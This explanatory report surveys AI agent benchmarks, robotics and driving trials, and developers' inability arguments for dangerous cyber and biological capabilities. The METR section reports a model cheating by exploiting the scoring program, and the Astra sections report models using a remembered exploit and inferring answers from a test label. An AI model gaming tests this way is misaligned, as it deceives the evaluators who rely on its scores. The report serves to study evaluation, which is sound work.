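*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that starts with a brief request, where the agent must decide which documents matter and whether the request's premise is true. Professionals wrote 50 tasks in healthcare and 80 in finance, which would take a person an estimated average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours respectively. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Some agents accepted a premise that the records contradicted, or carried a wrong figure through an otherwise consistent analysis.

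An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median healthcare task has 47.5 of them. An agent with about a 97% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would have a pass rate of 24.7% on such a task, because 0.971^47.5 is roughly 0.247. Real errors cluster, so Opus 5.5 probably met less than 97% of the criteria. Even so, an agent can have a low pass rate when its work is mostly correct.

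In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular work done by Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which the models had to gather context and use tools. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. This score gives partial credit, unlike Finley and colleagues' pass rate, so it does not mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks or that they were more than twice as good as Opus 5.5 was in healthcare.

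### An exam made from finished projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reports both kinds of score. Its 1,490 tasks, most of them private, cover 55 fields and come from projects that professionals had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Programs check the agent's files against a hidden reference solution, and an AI judge is used only for things that are hard to check by rule, such as video.

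The best combination in the paper was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, which earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Its results at the three levels of difficulty were:

| Level | Tasks with full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% |

One could accurately say that the agent failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, or that it earned nearly two-thirds of the marks at the easiest level. Neither figure shows how much work a person would need to finish the job. One wrong dimension may take a minute to correct in a floor plan but make a machined part worthless.

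Scores also varied by field. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues classified about three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in the Claude Code harness as misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures mainly to a lack of specialised knowledge. Agents also often wrote scripts for work that professionals do in graphical software.

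PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, as saying they made the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. A result from mid-2026 cannot settle those predictions. By 23 November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. Version 1.1 has a different set of 122 public tasks, so the rise from 24.0% does not measure progress precisely. But on the new set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and the later Astra scored 42.6%, which suggests that part of the improvement is real.

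### Zeros in finance and law

Kan and colleagues published GDPx on 2 November. It covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

These zeros do not show that the models are useless in those fields. Opus 5.5 passed almost a quarter of its attempts at Finley and colleagues' finance tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, a legal benchmark listed by Snorkel AI. Kan and colleagues write about the difficulty of making tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The low scores partly reflect the choice to use tasks this hard, as they did on the ARC-AGI tests at launch.

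Safety filters may also account for some of the low scores on GDPx. The filters in Opus 5.5 and Astra sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields.

The publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells subscriptions to its research, and 14 specialised data companies helped make the test. Such companies supply training tasks to AI developers, so they may profit from a test that shows what models still need to learn. The same concern applies to *DAYJOB*, which comes from the data vendor Surge AI. Independent replication would therefore be useful, and Finley and colleagues make it easier by releasing all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks.

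### ShellBench's hundred errands

ShellBench, published on 24 November, covers personal errands and is the nearest thing so far to a test of work like Ajeya Cotra's birthday party. Koc and colleagues based its 100 tasks on more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. A typical task has a short request and a workspace of 188 files, some of them outdated or misleading. The researchers tested all but one combination of 12 models and five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort. With three attempts at each task, this made 53,100 runs.

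Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, at about a sixth of Astra's estimated cost. Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, one or two on 26.3%, and none on 24.9%. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have failed all three attempts on only about 5% of them, so many of its failures come from tasks it consistently gets wrong.

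Many attempts failed narrowly. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it has a private booking that evening. The agent chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the answer did not name all the files that supported it. The user had asked for those files, so omitting any was a mistake, but it received the same mark as choosing a closed restaurant.

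Other mistakes would matter more to the user. In 40.3% of attempts at a task about freight bills, the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* also reports that agents failed to allow for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of attempts. That figure needs some care, because an answer also failed if it did not mention the pickup.

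### How much of a failure belongs to the model?

Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness has little effect, because the averages for the five harnesses range only from 42.9% to 45.2%. But an average over many models can hide large effects on one of them:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
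| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |

Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 in Pi but lower in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full scores almost 18 points lower in Claude Code than in Pi. It failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, which Koc and colleagues take to mean that it left no files. This never happened in Pi. Excluding those runs would raise its Claude Code score from 38.1% to about 47%, closing roughly half the gap. These failures suggest a poor fit between model and harness more than an inability to run errands.

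On *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 7.2% of tasks in the Codex harness and 20.5% in OpenClaw, so anyone who tested it only in Codex would have badly underestimated it.

However, choosing a better one of these harnesses raises Astra's ShellBench score only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The scoring rules matter more, since Astra's average rose to 74.7% when Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information. The other quarter of its attempts failed for different reasons, and most of those failures were probably due to the model.

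Some of the failures may be grading errors. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being compared, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. People who checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Because one failed criterion fails the whole attempt, a judge that is too strict can lower the scores considerably.

The researchers also have an interest in the comparison, since several of them, including the lead author, work on OpenClaw. OpenClaw had the highest average score, but only by a hundredth of a point. The researchers did not test the software that companies build into consumer assistants, so the scores may not match what customers experience.

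### Code that passes the tests

Software has long seemed easier to grade, because a program can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and runs tests on its fix. OpenAI audited two versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty tests. A test might require a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. If one task in ten had such a test, an agent that fixed every bug could score only 90% unless it guessed the names or remembered the published solutions. A score of 100% would therefore be a reason to suspect that the agent had remembered solutions.

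The opposite error is also common, where code passes every test but is too badly organised for the software's maintainers to accept. Redwood Research describes two large software projects in which an agent did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code quality was low. Senior SWE-bench, another benchmark that Snorkel AI lists, is meant to capture this with a "tasteful solve rate", on which the best model, Opus 5.5, scores 39.3%. A claim that AI can or cannot write software should therefore state whether the code only has to work or also has to be good enough to keep.

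### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

*H* is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos a 50% chance of success at 16 hours and an 80% chance at about three hours, which implies a β of about 0.83. On that curve, Mythos would reach 95% only on tasks of about half an hour or less.

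The horizon depends heavily on what counts as success. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. The 11-hour estimate counts cheating as failure. The range is wide because small changes in the curve move the 50% point a long way. With the same β as Mythos, a model with a horizon of 11 hours would succeed on 42% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours on 91%. Reclassifying about half of the attempts at 16-hour tasks would be enough to move the estimate from 11 hours to 270.

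Neither figure is a good measure of capability. When a model cheats on a task, its ability to do that task honestly remains untested. An employer could still reasonably count the attempt as a failure, because the work was not done. To test that ability, METR would need to repeat the tasks in a form that leaves no way to cheat.

Time horizons also fit some kinds of work badly, so a client cannot rely on one to decide which projects to give to an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that took people longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but models still could not do it in July. They did finish, in minutes, some digital art that would take a person hours.

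### Is hard-to-check work the real gap?

One explanation for this uneven record is that AI agents do well when someone can easily check the result. The strongest support comes from Redwood Research's evidence on software. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this thousands of times, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood's researcher estimated that by March 2026 a well-run agent had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that needed few new ideas and would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks it could complete 90% of the time would be much shorter. The estimate rests largely on one researcher's projects, most of which the report does not identify, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

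Redwood thinks AI performance drops most sharply between tasks the agent can check as it works and tasks only the developer can check. *Agents' Last Exam* fits this view. Its scoring programs can easily identify a correct answer, but the agent never sees the reference solution. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular set of command-line tasks, but 23.3% on the exam's own command-line tasks. But the exam's tasks are also longer and more specialised, so checking may not be the main reason for the gap.

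On the Remote Labor Index, checking a project can take as much skill as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which only someone who opened the model would notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. An agent that misjudges finished work this badly will also struggle to correct its own.

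Other results do not fit the explanation. AI agents do relatively well at logos and advertisements, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, but Welingelichte Kringen reports that they often fail the index's programming projects. In the restaurant task, an agent could have reread the request and noticed that the user wanted the files named. Redwood's researcher also gave the agent an easily checked problem in AI research, and it made only a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress. The agent could check its results, but it had trouble finding good ideas for improving them and deciding which to pursue.

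"Hard-to-check work" is therefore too broad to be a specified gap, but researchers could test whether agents fail because they can't check their work. They could run the same agent twice on each of 100 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, with the same budget and a full list of requirements both times. In one run, the agent could submit drafts to a program that reported which requirements each draft failed, without revealing the solution. If most of the failures disappeared in that run, the agent mainly lacked a way to check its work. If it still failed after many drafts, it lacked the knowledge or skill to do the task.

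## Driving and housework

All the work in those tests happens on a computer, but sceptics often point to physical tasks that ordinary people find easy. On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, replied that there was still no level-5 self-driving car. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data. NDTV (2026) also quotes him as saying that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training".

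LeCun's post makes one claim about what machines can do and another about how much practice they need. It also treats "AI" as a single thing, although Claude did the mathematics and different software drives taxis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk did not name the model he meant. Driverless taxis are relevant to the argument if "AI" means everything the field has built, but not if it means one system that should be able to learn anything. The right test of that second meaning would be to have Claude or Astra try to drive a car.

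LeCun has a commercial interest in the answer. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models. The company's "world models" are meant to learn from the physical world and predict the consequences of actions.

### Driverless taxis and level 5

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 4, the car does all the driving within stated limits, such as one part of a city, and can bring itself to a safe stop without a person taking over. At level 5, the car must be able to drive anywhere and in any conditions that a competent human driver could manage.

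Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates at level 4. It was open to the public in 14 cities by 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there, which is a commercial problem rather than a driving failure.

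Waymo's service areas are small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures ranging from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company made this expansion, equal to about 650 square kilometres, in October. Altogether, the areas cover around 5,000 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 2,000 of the United States. These boundaries don't show where Waymo's cars would fail, since the company may stay out of a town because it has no permit or expects too few customers.

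One reply to LeCun was that "superhuman" self-driving cars already carry passengers. Some evidence supports this within the cars' service areas. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. The data cover only roads the company chose and end in January 2025, before most of the recent expansion.

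They also cover too few miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people. If a car has fatal crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without one is:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rm)

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that was equally dangerous would have about a 5% chance (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05) of driving 300 million miles without one. A tester would need about that many miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that the car was no more dangerous than human drivers.

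For level 5, the tester would also need evidence from every kind of road and weather. Suppose ten conditions, such as darkness, snow, flooding, or a police officer directing traffic by hand, can each be present or absent. They combine in 1,024 ways, and driving 300 million miles in each combination would total more than 300 billion miles. The tester could reduce this number by counting minor crashes, which are much more common, or by using simulation. But the tester would then have to assume that minor crashes predict fatal ones, or that the simulation includes any unexpected situation the car might meet. Level 5 also covers conditions that nobody thought to put on the list.

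No human driver passes such a test either. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour in one town and assumes the skill will carry over to other roads, because with people it usually does. There is much less reason to assume this of an AI system, which is a new kind of driver.

So LeCun is right that there is no level-5 car, but his claim is a poor measure of progress. It stays true as long as there is one road that a competent person could drive and the car could not, however good the cars become elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* shows him making much the same argument in April 2024. A more useful test would draw 1,000 journeys at random from all those that Americans make in a year, including rural and winter ones. The car and a group of licensed drivers would attempt each journey, and the tester would count how many the car completed safely without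 help from a person, including remote staff.

### Twenty hours or 17 years

Another reply to LeCun was that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". His own figures support this. He estimated in a speech, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, that the public text on the internet is about 10^14 bytes, roughly the visual information a child receives in four years. At that rate, before the first driving lesson, a 17-year-old has taken in more than four times as much data as that text contains. The teenager also knows what pedestrians and ice are, and has probably watched other people drive for years.

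LeCun could accept all this, because he thinks AI systems need the intuitive understanding of the world that babies acquire. The disagreement is then about whether a machine with plenty of general experience could also learn to drive in 20 hours. Driverless taxis provide no evidence on this, since their developers had no reason to limit the driving data. A developer could test it by training a model on everything except driving, giving it 20 hours in a car with an instructor, and entering it for an ordinary driving test. A model that passed would match the teenager but, like other new drivers, would still be far from level 5.

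### The coffee test and the humanoid olympics

LeCun did not name a specific task in his remark about eight-year-olds. The remark can't apply to every physical task, because at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung (2026) argues in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that laundry would be a better test of whether robots are ready for everyday life.

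Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed a more specific test, in which a robot makes a cup of coffee in an ordinary home that it has never seen, so it can't rehearse there. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. But the test as usually stated has no set number of homes, time limit or required success rate. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at the whole test under controlled conditions.

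In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 chores for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and filmed himself doing them. The chores are divided into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot must do the chore by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, within ten times Holson's own time. The table shows the results after about three months.

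| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done by IHMC Robotics in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
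| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done by Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange: done only with a tool, which the rules forbid |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did the work wherever the table names no company. It announced its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, like picking up a chess piece, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total appears to include the orange, which the company does not count.

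An unclaimed medal doesn't always mean that robots lack the ability. The medal for the self-closing push door was still unclaimed after a robot had got through the pull door, which Holson considers harder, probably because nobody had submitted an entry. Physical Intelligence failed the dress shirt task because its robot's gripper is too wide for the sleeve. That is a limit of the hand, and it doesn't show whether the model could control a narrower one.

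Physical Intelligence started with a model it had trained on many other robot tasks, then trained it further on each chore, using less than nine hours of additional data for most of them. When the company instead started from a model trained on images and text but not on robot data, the robot completed none of the chores. Like LeCun's teenager, the robot needs only hours of practice on a new task after long general training.

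It was much less dependable, though, succeeding 52% of the time on average. A contest judged on one good video doesn't show this. At that rate, a robot has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about a 4% chance of succeeding in all five. By the definitions used for other AI systems, most of these abilities are probably unreliable rather than missing, although the company says it could have done more to raise the success rate.

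Physical Intelligence's robots have no sense of force, which Holson had thought a robot would need to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Cameras on their wrists show how the gripper and the object bend, and this turned out to be enough. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and he guessed three to ten years for the dress shirt.

But he also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) suspect that the robot had trained on the particular locks in the videos, because it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Holson has since published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover, for which a robot may take up to 46 minutes. The new tasks still do not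 have to be done in an unfamiliar home.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed "useful tasks involving robotics, such as household work" among the things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do. They wrote that the best robot models could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, but still coped badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. The same month, Rivière and Denain judged folding laundry and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use. They found little evidence that robots could do most other chores in homes they hadn't trained in. Operating unfamiliar appliance controls was still an open problem, which matters for the coffee test. Developers have since claimed some success with kitchen appliances in new surroundings.

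The largest of the newer trials came in September. Figure, a Californian company, rented 30 homes for its humanoid robot, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the conditions, which were stricter than Holson's in several ways:

- The training data for each chore came from other places, and none of the test toys, towels or bedding had appeared in it.
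- Figure used one fixed version of the model for each chore in all 30 homes.
- The company set the scoring rules beforehand. For example, the four corners of a towel had to meet within an inch, and the robot had three minutes per towel.
- Only a complete chore counted, and any human intervention for safety made the attempt a failure.

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). A version without the general training on human behaviour succeeded 8% or 9% of the time, depending on the report. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer-reviewed.

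If the figures are right, robots can do some useful housework in a stranger's home, and the February statement is no longer true in its plainest sense. It is still true if "useful" means the owner can rely on the robot. Rivière and Denain suggest a household robot would need to succeed more than 90% of the time at laundry folding and cleaning to open up a large market. 1X, a competitor, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise it during harder tasks. A chore NEO completes under such supervision would not count as a success in Figure's trial.

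Figure's result supports LeCun's claim about practice. The company's collection of human behaviour videos reportedly grows by about 35 minutes every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, while an eight-year-old has been awake for only about 40,000 hours. The comparison is imperfect because a child also learns by touching and moving things, but the robot clearly needs far more recorded experience to learn three chores, and it still does them less reliably than most adults.

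The trial is weak evidence about general-purpose AI, since Figure trained this model from scratch on its own videos instead of starting with one already trained on images and language. Attempts to control robots with GPT-6 Astra provide better evidence. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by Grid Robotics, cites an early evaluation in which Astra, without extra training on the tasks, outperformed models trained specifically for robots on many benchmarks. According to the paper, studies of Astra differ in how much task knowledge they supply and how many actions they allow, so their scores are hard to compare. Success on these benchmarks also doesn't show that Astra could control a robot in an unfamiliar home.

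As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to show a robot completing even Figure's three chores in 90% of attempts in homes new to it. Repeating the trial could close this well-specified gap. Researchers could also test LeCun's comparison in the same houses by showing 30 eight-year-olds each chore once and doing the same for a robot with no previous training on that chore. They would score both by Figure's rules, under which some of the children would probably fail the towel chore.

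## How developers argue that a dangerous capability is absent

A developer that wrongly concludes a model cannot help anyone build a weapon may release it without the protections it needs. Several developers have therefore adopted safety frameworks, which set out what they must do when a model reaches a particular level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, even during development. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to show that the model falls below that level.

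An *inability argument* is a case, based on tests, that a system cannot do a particular harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the system be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer removed every restriction and released it openly. A system that could do the harm but refuses does not meet this standard. Its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will prevent the harm or that the system will reliably avoid doing it.

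Developers normally want high scores, but when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a low score lets them release it sooner and with fewer precautions.

### The steps of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It has roughly five steps:

1. The developer defines the harm by naming an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
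2. The developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string of text.
3. The testers elicit the model's best performance and stop only when more effort brings little improvement.
4. The developer sets the pass mark low enough to leave a margin, because attackers may find better methods or have private training data that the testers lack.
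5. The developer repeats the tests when the tools, the model or the known methods of attack change.

The second step works only if the proxy tasks are at least as easy as causing the harm. A model that fails harder tasks may still be able to cause it. Many benchmarks are too hard for this purpose because their makers choose tasks that current models fail, so a score of zero on one would be poor evidence of safety. Testers also need to know how well people of different skill levels do on the proxy tasks, or they can't tell which score would amount to real help.

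The margin between a model's score and the threshold may have to be large. Changing only the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.4's score on *Agents' Last Exam*, so a model that falls slightly short of a threshold could easily cross it with better software. Developers need the most foresight when they release a model openly, since they cannot withdraw it once other people have copies.

### What a run of failures shows

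If a model has the same independent chance *p* of success on every attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 50 attempts without a success, the bound is 5.8%, so the model might still succeed about once in 17 attempts. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

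An attacker who can try many times needs only a small chance of success:

| True chance per attempt | Chance that 50 test attempts all fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 63.2% |

A 5% chance of success is more worrying when attempts are easy to repeat and check. An attempt to exploit a piece of software may take only some computing, and the attacker can quickly see whether it worked. In a biology laboratory, an attempt can take weeks and use up materials, and a failure can be hard to diagnose.

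The bound also depends on its assumptions. Fifty attempts at one challenge give little evidence about other challenges, and if every attempt uses the same poor prompt, the bound applies only to what the model does with that prompt.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called *zero-days*, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

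"Cannot rule out" meant that OpenAI could no longer make the inability argument. Without waiting for proof that Astra had the ability, the company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the stronger claim that Astra met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at this level. The evidence included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI was rightly cautious about that score, because on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The company therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than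 GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

The most relevant evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

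The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account.

Differences between the tests may explain this. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Failures in one test do not disprove successes in another. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but the formula gives an upper bound of 35% for seven failures. Even if those seven were a random sample of such challenges, Astra might be able to solve a third of all such challenges.

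OpenAI's evidence for the word "many" in its own definition is weaker. Its published account describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. It doesn't name them because the flaws may still be open, so outsiders have to take part of the judgement on trust. Wrongly concluding that a model has a dangerous capability is less dangerous than wrongly concluding that it lacks one, but it still has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

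*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would become less central as models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI has now retired its own capture-the-flag test because the scores are saturated. Its case for releasing Astra depends on safeguards, including training that made the model refuse 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help.

### Astra's results in biology

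OpenAI still makes an inability argument about Astra in biology. The company treats the model as High, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but concludes that it is below Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat.

In the tests for the High level, a refusal can easily be mistaken for inability. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% threshold, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct, which raises the score to 90%. These figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Excluding the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra passes the threshold by either method.

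For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI also ran three of these tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and for those three the table gives the better of the two results.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
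| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The argument is structured correctly. OpenAI points out that the protein test is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model can't design something new either. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so Astra probably hadn't seen the answers.

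The thresholds are the weak part of the argument. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says that three of them, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set. An attacker also may not need to make such predictions, since a skilled team might use specialised software or test many variants in a laboratory. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

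One of the tests OpenAI is retiring shows why a score of zero needs checking. Each question asked the model to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software, which is one reason OpenAI is retiring the test. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Choosing one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the questions more than how much biology it knew.

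SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release and found little or no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on some measures. But two versions of Astra were the first models in SecureBio's tests to produce workable protein designs within the time and computing limits. This is a reason to repeat the tests soon, though it does not show that Astra is at the Critical level.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

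Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2 covers new weapons.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and applied its CB-1 protections. It later treated Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections. For these models, the company has to argue only that they lack CB-2 capabilities.

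Developers now find it harder to argue that a dangerous capability is absent. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it judged that they fell short of the CB-2 threshold but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

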